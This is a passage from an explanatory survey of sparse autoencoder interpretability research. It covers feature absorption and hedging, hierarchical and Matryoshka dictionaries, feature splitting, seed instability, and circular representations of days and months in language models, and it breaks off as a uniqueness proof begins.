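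Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and compared it with absorption. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as the SAE gets wider, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Hedging also requires only that the features be correlated. In their toy experiments, a latent for one feature included part of a positively correlated feature's direction unless the sparsity penalty was high enough. If the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature's direction. It included none of that direction when the two features were statistically independent.

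To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift as that part was removed. They compared the shift along the new latents' directions with the shift along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed far more hedging than wider ones, but hedging did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In one case they added a single latent, which came to detect style-sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

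A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child direction from the parent's detecting direction, and hedging adds some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the small dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two errors cancel out.

In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked well for all three. With the best weight, the SAE still absorbed the parent slightly into the rarest child and mixed some of the most common child into the parent. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each dictionary's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, but not all, over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

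Matryoshka latents can also differ between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a stable core by training repeatedly and keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds with about 65,000 latents, the core contained 197 latents. But each round began with the previous core's detecting directions frozen, so the result shows that these latents were still useful, not that training from scratch would find them again.

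### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the SAE chooses its active latents. It uses an old algorithm called matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. The method is meant to capture dictionaries in which features at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but features at the same level may overlap. This is close to the geometry in the previous section, where the animal direction was orthogonal to the step from animal to mammal.

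One test used artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were top-level, and three of those had three children each. Standard SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. A Matryoshka SAE avoided this but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships, as long as features at the same level didn't overlap too much.

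Results on a language model were less encouraging. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. The matching-pursuit SAE gave the best reconstructions but did significantly worse on absorption than a standard SAE.

Our example suggests one reason. Take a dictionary with p and the diagonal direction. On "sand", which produces p, the algorithm picks p and finishes in one step. On "short", it picks the diagonal, which matches better than p (1.41 against 1), and again finishes in one step. A dictionary with separate directions for the two features would need two steps for "short". With enough steps, both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, but the absorbed dictionary has the advantage when steps are limited.

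Cao and colleagues build the implication into their SAE. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and is set to zero unless that parent is active. During training, latents that never fire are periodically moved to new parents. Plascencia points to an older version of this idea in sparse coding, where researchers imposed a tree on the directions in a dictionary.

On GPT-2 small, the tree-structured SAE did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed the activations better. Because its structure is rigid, it also had more latents that never fire than the other designs did. Siblings, or latents with the same parent, fired together less than 3% of the time. Cao and colleagues count this as a strength because siblings then cover different cases, but it also means that siblings nearly exclude one another.

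Each link in the tree works much like one of Carnap's meaning postulates, such as "if 'short', then 'starts with S'". But the SAE has to learn these links from data, and two latents can fire together without being related in meaning. For example, one latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", and whenever it fired, the time latent fired weakly too. A rule based only on firing would classify political parties as a kind of time. Similarly, a latent that had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of tokens came out as the parent of many others.

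Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child latent is active, and require the parent's and the child's directions to both closely match the probe's. The time latent fails this test as a parent of the political latent. Their training loss encourages the SAE to meet the condition, but some links in the finished trees still violate it.

A tree also gives each latent only one direct parent. "Short" starts with S and is usually an adjective, but neither feature implies the other. If we put "short" under one of these features, the tree can't show that it also belongs under the other.

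## Einstein and the red square: features that break into further features

"Short" starts with S and is usually an adjective, so a latent for "short" could be a unit of its own or a bundle of more general features. The same uncertainty applies to almost any specific latent in a large dictionary. If most of them are bundles, latents aren't indivisible, and if the bundles also change between training runs, the list of latents isn't unique.

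### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when they trained SAEs of several sizes on one small language model. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing computer files as text, in which "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=". The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern the researchers called feature splitting.

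Of the three latents, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third was hard to interpret at first, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This was the clue that it fired on base64 that decodes to readable ASCII text. The latents also differed in how they affected the model's predictions. The digit latent gave much less support to a digit as the next token, probably because the model's vocabulary joins neighbouring digits into one token.

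Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise. But latents found at one dictionary size could both split and merge at the next size, so they didn't form a simple tree.

One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that such latents come from the sparsity penalty, which favours one latent for a combination, such as "the" in mathematical prose, over two for its parts. A wider SAE can have latents for longer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. On Till's account, a larger dictionary may therefore match the true features less closely. It may also omit rare features, because a latent for a common combination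 can lower the loss more than one for a rare feature.

We can't use a lower loss to decide who is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case in which a random dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two. Another approach is to check whether the number of features levels off as dictionaries grow. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tried this on small networks whose task allowed only a limited number of meaningful features. The count levelled off when the L1 penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept growing up to the largest dictionary, which had 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. So splitting can stop, but in this test whether it did depended on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

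### Five latents or six

Suppose that every object in some data is red, green or blue, and is either a square or a circle. An SAE can have five latents, one for each colour and shape, or six latents for composites such as "red square". Both dictionaries can reconstruct everything perfectly. If the five directions have length 1 and are at right angles, they compare as follows:

| | Five separate latents | Six composite latents |
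|---|---|---|
| Latents active per object | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per object | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Pairs of latents that can be active together | 6 of 10 | 0 of 15 |

When colour and shape have separate latents, red excludes blue and square excludes circle, but any colour can go with either shape. If the latents are composites such as "red square", each one excludes all the others. The objects are the same in both cases, but the sparsity penalty has turned two factors that vary independently into six mutually exclusive cases.

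A dictionary needs far more latents to cover every combination of features than to cover each feature separately, as in the earlier example of ten colours and ten shapes. We should therefore expect larger dictionaries to contain more composite latents.

As with Moss's colours, we can't tell from logic alone which dictionary is more basic, but the geometry is a reason to prefer the separate latents. The step from red square to red circle is the same as the step from blue square to blue circle, so the six composites are the corners of a triangular prism, which needs only three dimensions. Six exclusive categories with nothing in common would usually form a simplex in five dimensions. Someone with only the composite latents could therefore work out from their directions that the composites share parts.

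### Stitching two dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such shared parts in real models. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

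They tested completeness by "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, they call it a novel latent, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it increases the error, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. They use reconstruction latents to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified the latents by direction. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

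By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's average error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues could turn each SAE into the next larger one, up to 12,288 latents, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

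The smaller dictionaries therefore left out some information, rather than just describing it all more coarsely. The larger ones were also incomplete, because the error was still falling at the largest size. But the first doubling reduced the error from 2.72 to 2.22, and the last only from 1.21 to 1.14, so these results don't rule out a much larger dictionary that leaves out very little.

The sorting rule can also misclassify a composite as a novel latent. A "red square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both red and square, just above the threshold. A composite of three orthogonal features, such as "large red square", has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error, so many must have been new, but probably not all.

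### What the Einstein latent is made of

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "red square" would resemble both red and square. To break down such latents, Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. Their meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries and had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

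The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Rugby latent included sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues tested whether such lists are informative by asking GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to use them to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from smaller ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are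 therefore roughly combinations of latents from smaller ones.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, which is a lot for four meta-latents. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector, though training would raise this somewhat. But nearly half the variance remains unexplained, and that part may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck.

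The parts could also come from absorption. If the general latent for scientists does not activate on "Einstein", the Einstein latent has to include the scientist direction, and the meta-SAE will then find that direction as one of its parts. The model may still have an indivisible Einstein feature that always occurs with the scientist feature. The experiment therefore shows that many *latents* have parts, but not that the model's features do.

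Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. One objection is that they studied only ten SAEs, eight of them from one layer of a small 2019 model, and decomposed the latents of just one. They acknowledge that they covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. Peng and colleagues have since derived a more hopeful prediction, that larger dictionaries recover more of the most common atomic features.

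Some composites may also come from allowing the wrong number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features if too few latents are active on average, and mix them in other ways if too many are, and that most commonly used SAEs are affected. In the coloured shapes example, an SAE limited to one latent per object has to learn composites. If it can use two, separate latents for colour and shape reconstruct every object just as well as composites do. But nobody knows in advance how many features a real activation contains.

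### Same data, different seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a number called the seed. If there were one correct list of latents and training reliably found it, the seed wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

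They matched the latents in the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the directions the latents detect and once using the directions they add. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

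Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another run fired on characters inside longer words, often foreign ones. So any single run misses some interpretable latents that other runs find. The share of latents that matched across runs fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

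Later work suggests that the disagreement is concentrated in certain latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of the latents in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The researchers compared only the directions that latents add, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also more often detected fragments of words, while the stable ones more often detected phrases or broader groups of meanings.

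The percentages depend heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared three seeds on an even smaller Pythia model. About 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% with 128 active, and only 3% with 256. This makes it hard to say how unstable SAEs are in general. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

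Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their directions differ. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two people could use different axes and both describe every point on it correctly. Gerasimov and colleagues ran an artificial test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This is like Button's complaint about independent propositions, that there are too many solutions and no reason to choose one. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

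Missing rows in the truth table can cause instability too. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), training stably recovers features that are sparse and independent. If the "neither" row is missing, meaning that two features are never both absent, recovery depends on the angle between their directions.

Stability doesn't show that a latent is indivisible, however. If composites have a lower loss, "red square" could turn up in every run. The most stable SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested used the L1 penalty, with about 81% of latents stable and almost none unstable, and this is the same penalty that rewards composites. (They also explained less of the variance, 83% against 89% for SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.)

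### Penalising latents that come apart

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make latents more atomic by training the main SAE and a meta-SAE together. If vᵢ is a latent's direction and v̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the latent adds a penalty proportional to

exp(−‖vᵢ − v̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

This penalty is close to 1 when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild the direction, and close to 0 when it can't. The constant σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls off. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the main SAE keeps moving its directions away from whatever the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

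Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The main measure was co-occurrence. Levinson computed φ, the correlation between two latents being active, for each pair and averaged its absolute value. With the best settings, this average fell by 7.5%. Scores on an automated interpretability test rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error (L2) also rose, by 9.3%. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions for the real activations raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

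The drop in co-occurrence may be smaller than it looks. Co-occurrence averaged 0.00227 in the baseline, an ordinary SAE, and about 0.00210 with the penalty. But four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. If Levinson measured them the same way, the reduction compared with those four is only about 2%.

Levinson's examples are words with several uses. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the penalised SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". Both new latents scored lower on the interpretability test (0.68 and 0.17) than the old one (0.73), even though the split seems like an improvement, since the two uses have little in common but their spelling.

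Even a large drop in co-occurrence would be poor evidence that latents are atomic. If the six kinds of coloured shape are equally common, the average size of φ is 0.25 for the five separate latents and 0.20 for the six composites. With ten colours and ten shapes, the averages are about 0.053 and 0.010 respectively. The composites look more independent by this measure because two rare latents that exclude each other are almost uncorrelated.

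Levinson answers the objection that the new latents are merely more specialised by arguing that in a true split, the old latent will also co-occur strongly with several new ones. The old "too" latent has a φ of 0.71 with one of its two new latents and 0.80 with the other. But if an SAE replaced its red latent with "red square" and "red circle", the old latent would have a φ of 0.63 with each, so the test doesn't distinguish separating two meanings from splitting one feature into composites.

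The penalty targets atomicity more directly than the co-occurrence measure does, but it can also penalise latents that are already atomic. Suppose the meta-SAE learns the three colours and two shapes as its meta-latents. It can then perfectly rebuild "red square" from two of them and "red" from one, so both latents incur the full penalty. General features like "red" or "scientist" are also the ones a meta-SAE is most likely to learn, because so many latents share them. When Levinson made the penalty about three times as strong, reconstruction error rose by 13 to 20%, and co-occurrence rose by about 3% instead of falling. Levinson attributes this to too strong a penalty forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflects real structure in the data.

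## Days of the week and shades of colour: features that exclude one another

Overlapping directions make sense for the days of the week, which exclude one another, as colours do at a point, but also come in a fixed order. Giving Monday and Tuesday more similar directions than Monday and Thursday would help a model represent that order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models place the days on a circle. They argue that the circle is a single two-dimensional feature.

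### When a feature really has two dimensions

We can combine any two one-dimensional features and call the result two-dimensional, so Engels and colleagues need a rule for identifying features that are truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates split into two parts that either are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent for place names, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in either way.

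A feature whose values exclude one another can still be reducible. If four categories each have their own direction and sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, they split into parts that never occur together. Four equally common colours at the corners of a square split into two independent parts, which are Moss's two propositions.

Seven days at equal distances around a circle don't split in either way. If they had two independent parts, the seven points would form a rectangular grid, and seven points can only do that by lying in a single row. They don't split into exclusive parts either, because most days need both coordinates. (Four seasons on a circle would form a square, so by this definition they would count as two independent yes-or-no features.)

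Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature fits them. One measure is the largest share of the feature's points lying in a thin band around a straight line, or around a flat surface in higher dimensions. If seven equally common days each have their own direction, Monday's coordinate is zero on the other six days. Those six therefore lie on one flat surface, and the share is 6/7, or about 86%. On the circle, no straight line passes through more than two days, so the share is 2/7, or about 29%.

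The other measure is how much we can learn about one coordinate from the other, using the axes for which we learn least. For points on a circle, this is never zero. The coordinates are at right angles and uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because a point at the far right can't also be at the top.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, they found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two measures. They found only the circles for days and months among about 2,000 groups from the open model Mistral 7B. They don't know whether features like these are rare or their method misses most of them.

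### Calendar sums on a circle

A circle in a plot may play no part in what the model does. To check whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered 143 and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, but only 29 and 31 of the 49 day questions, respectively. GPT-2 did no better than guessing on either task, even though it has the circles. Although the two larger models could answer many of the questions in words, they failed when the same sums were written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

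The researchers then changed the starting day inside the two larger models. They trained a probe to find the plane in which the activations for the seven days best fit a circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about Friday, so two dimensions out of thousands were enough to specify the day.

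The plane they found from SAE latents, without labels, worked nearly as well as the probe's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe's plane left the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, and the SAE's plane by 2.01. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave 2.32, while the probe's had no useful effect. This suggests that the SAE's plane captures something the model itself uses across layers, although the comparison covers only one task in one model.

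### Monday plus Wednesday

The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 tended to give mutually exclusive features opposite directions, such as +1 for red and −1 for green. This worked because those networks set negative readings to zero, so a green point's reading of −1 for red became 0. If a point could be both red and green, the two values would cancel and both readings would be 0.

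A line has room for only two opposite directions, but a plane can hold seven, one for each day, if the threshold is higher. If the days are spaced 51.4° apart on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday's direction has a cosine of 0.62 with Monday's and Wednesday's, and a lower cosine with the other days. A Tuesday detector that subtracts 0.63 from the cosine and ignores negative results therefore responds only to Tuesday.

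This works only while no two days occur together. Nothing in an additive code stops us from adding two of them, and the results are perfectly good vectors:

| Sum | Direction of the result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Monday + Tuesday | Halfway between them | 1.80 |
| Monday + Wednesday | Exactly Tuesday's | 1.25 |
| Monday + Thursday | Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.45 |
| All seven days | None | 0 |

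Wittgenstein complained that our notation lets us write "red and blue here", which he thought was nonsense. In the additive code, by contrast, "Monday and Wednesday" has a meaning, but the wrong one, as if "red here" and "blue here" together meant "purple here".

Engels and colleagues tested how Mistral responds to such vectors by moving the activation to points all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the radius of the circle, and recording the model's top answer each time. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the model should treat Monday plus Wednesday as Tuesday rather than reject the combination. Asked for two days later, it should answer Thursday.

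Recording only the top answer hides whether the model divides its confidence between two days. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give some reason to suspect that it does. When they gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average position for one value of a concept to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. A point between two days may therefore mean "one or the other" rather than "both".

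Some points between the days are also meaningful. In Mistral, tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. "Very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than plain "Monday" does. A rule that excluded everything between the days would therefore exclude meaningful points, such as the direction of Saturday plus Sunday.

### What rules the combination out

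The exclusion originates in the text, because Engels and colleagues examined the activation at the token that names the day, and a single token names only one day. In "Open Monday and Tuesday", each day has its own token, with its own vector. A model might well need to represent both days at once at the end of that phrase, but each of the calendar questions had only one starting day.

The SAE's decoder allows any combination of latents, since it adds up whichever ones are active. If the Monday and Tuesday latents never fire together, the SAE learned this from the activations it was trained on.

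The model's last step does impose a kind of exclusion, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1. The model can't give both "Monday" and "Tuesday" a probability of 1, but this is true of any two tokens. The constraint also applies only to the model's output. Inside the model, the vectors for the two days can be added together like any others.

So the days exclude one another mainly because of the data, and different data can change which combinations of latents occur. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, looked for cases in which one latent fires only when another does, and found none among 3,700 active latents of a GPT-2 SAE on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. But on French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The network and the dictionary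 were the same in both tests, so changing the text was enough to remove a row from the two latents' truth table.

### When a latent for each day is stable

If the data contain seven mutually exclusive days, we might expect a good dictionary to have seven latents for them. Dorrell asks when such a dictionary could minimise squared error plus the L1 penalty. Dorrell's theory assumes the best possible latent values for each activation, which a real SAE's encoder only approximates.

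Suppose category j holds for a share qⱼ of the activations, and no category holds for a share q₀, which is above zero. Each category has one latent, and θₖⱼ is the angle between the directions of latents k and j. Dorrell proves that this code passes a test for being the best exactly when, for every k,

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

where the sum covers every category except k. A code passes if no small change that mixes some latents' activity into another's would lower the loss to first order, which means at a rate proportional to the size of the change.

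If the directions are at right angles, every cosine is zero and the sum is the total share of the other categories, so the code always passes. It also always passes if seven equally common days have directions evenly spaced around a circle. In that case the seven cosines, including a day's cosine of 1 with itself, add up to zero, so the sum is 1 − q₀.

Other arrangements are harder. In the worst case, one latent points in the opposite direction to all the others. For K equally common categories, the code passes even then if

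q₀ ≥ (K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is zero for two categories, 1/4 for three, and 5/12 (about 42%) for seven. It approaches one half as K grows.

We can derive 5/12 by placing six days at −1 on a line, the seventh at +1, and activations with no day at 0. The average L1 penalty is λ times the average distance from the SAE's fixed offset to the activations, so it is smallest when the offset is at their median. As long as the six days make up at most half of all activations, the median is 0 and the offset can stay there. Each day has a share of (1 − q₀)/7, so this requires 6(1 − q₀)/7 ≤ 1/2, or q₀ ≥ 5/12. If the six days were more common, the penalty would be smaller with the offset at −1, where those days need no latent.

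In ordinary text the condition is easy to meet, since very few tokens name a day. Colours are a harder case, because every point in the visual field has some colour, so q₀ is zero. Dorrell shows that latents at right angles then fail the test. With four equally common colours, the SAE can reduce the average penalty from λ to 0.87λ by moving its offset to the middle of the tetrahedron the colours form and pointing the four latents outwards, about 109° apart. The dictionary still has one latent per colour, but the latents' directions now depend on one of the colours always being present.

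The best dictionary must pass this test, but a dictionary that passes may still be worse than a very different one. The test also concerns only the dictionary, so we can't use it to determine whether the network has seven separate features for the days.

Dorrell's theory gives reason for caution about exclusive latents in general. Parent and child latents such as "starts with S" and "short" fail the test unless their directions are identical, but absorption produces exclusive latents that can pass it. So when two latents never fire together, the features behind them may exclude each other, or one may imply the other.

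### Curves and blocks as units

Bhalla and colleagues think that the mistake is to look for a separate unit for each day. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that days, ages, years and temperatures all lie on smooth curves or surfaces, with similar values close together. Colours form a bowl-like surface on which hue runs around a circle and lightness also varies. They call these shapes concept manifolds, and model an activation as the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds:

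x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Taken literally, this model rules out two days at once, because the manifold for days contributes only one point. Similarly, the gap in Wittgenstein's "( ) P T" has room for only one colour. But Bhalla and colleagues offer the model as a simplification and do not claim that real networks fit it.

An ordinary SAE has to cover a curve with straight directions, which it can do in many ways. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct them all with an average penalty of 1.27λ, while ten evenly spaced latents lower this to 1.03λ. But we can rotate all ten by any angle without changing the penalty, so no set is uniquely correct. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle like this, and the latents spread out around it with no natural starting point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason SAEs trained with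 different seeds learn different latents.

In Llama, each SAE latent covered a stretch of a curve and overlapped with others. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than it had dimensions. To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is on and −1 if it is off, and gives each pattern of latents a probability proportional to

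exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly latents i and j tend to fire together or apart. If Jᵢⱼ is −1, the odds that one latent is on are about 55 times lower when the other is on than when it is off. A negative J is therefore a soft version of Carnap's rule that red excludes blue, since it can make a combination very rare but could make it impossible only if J were infinitely negative.

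They tested this on three latents each for days, colours and temperature. Grouping the latents by the couplings J gave the right groups, and so did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles that way. So a dictionary contains some information about which of its latents exclude one another, but we have to look at when the latents fire to find it.

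Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into their dictionaries from the start, as blocks of several directions each. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the directions within an active block can combine in any way. Rotating a block's axes changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the axes are arbitrary and the unit is the whole plane or higher-dimensional space that the block spans.

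On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The tests on real networks all used vision models. In one of these, Meta's DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available.

Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves at particular angles, and later found SAE latents that do the same. Fel and colleagues then found one block that responds to curves at every angle and represents the angle as a position on a loop. The neurons and latents that had looked like separate detectors may each capture only part of this one feature.

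For days of the week, a block would also improve the notation. A dictionary with a latent for each day can encode "Monday and Wednesday" and "a strong Tuesday" differently, even if they add up to the same vector. In a block they have the same code, so the impossible combination has no code of its own. But the prior behind the block doesn't account for the circle on which the days lie. It treats every point in a ball as equally likely, including the centre, where there is no day.

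Grouping the days into one block removes the exclusions among them, but the independence assumption then applies to whole blocks. Engels and colleagues suppose that irreducible features are independent of one another, and Fel and colleagues assume in the proof for their penalty that each block switches on independently. However, a token that names a day usually doesn't name a month, so a block for days and a block for months would largely exclude each other at that token.

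### Can ordinary features make a curve?

Peng and colleagues reply that curves like these are consistent with one-dimensional features. They embedded the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" with one of Google's Gemini embedding models and kept only the values of twelve SAE latents related to months. When they plotted these values in the few dimensions with the most variation, the dates again formed a curve. They did the same with eight colour latents and 374 strongly coloured hex codes, such as "#FF0000" for red. The plots ignore the latents' directions, so the curves must come entirely from how strongly the latents fire.

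Suppose a date in late January has a value of 0.6 on the January latent and 0.4 on the February latent. As the year goes on, activity shifts from each latent to the next, and in late December it shifts back to the January latent. The dates then trace a closed loop in twelve dimensions, even if the twelve directions are all at right angles.

The twelve latents can produce the calendar's order by themselves only if those for neighbouring months overlap, which means they can't strictly exclude one another. If each latent had the same value on every day of its own month and zero on all other days, the months would be the corners of a simplex, all equally far apart, and nothing in the values would put February next to January.

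This reply shows that a curve in a plot doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis, but it gives little reason to prefer separate features. Bhalla and colleagues would expect the same plots, because latents that each cover part of a curve must preserve its shape to rebuild the activations well. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and colours by exploring the data, and used only one embedding model for the plots.

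The two sides disagree about whether the circle or each latent is the indivisible unit, but Monday and Tuesday aren't independent on either account. They are two values of one variable if the circle is the unit, and separate features that rarely occur together if the latents are the units.

The calendar questions are better evidence on that point than the plots, and they support the circle, at least for Mistral and Llama. If seven separate day features had directions at right angles, the differences between them would fill six dimensions, and a plane would capture only a third of the variation. Yet changing the position in a plane had almost the full effect. This test would be hard to repeat on the month latents, because an embedding model turns a text into a single vector and doesn't answer questions.

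## A 2026 test of the claim that atomic features exist

Peng and colleagues made their point about curves in a larger defence of atomic features, published in October 2026. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, prove that under certain conditions only one set of features fits it, and derive predictions that they test on real models. They used AI to complete the proofs and checked the results with the proof checker Lean. If they are right, many dictionaries disagree because they are too small or too sparse, and dictionaries should agree more as they grow.

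### Why only one dictionary fits

Their single postulate is the linear representation hypothesis, written as f(x) = Az(x). The M columns of A are the directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. There must also be a fixed γ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

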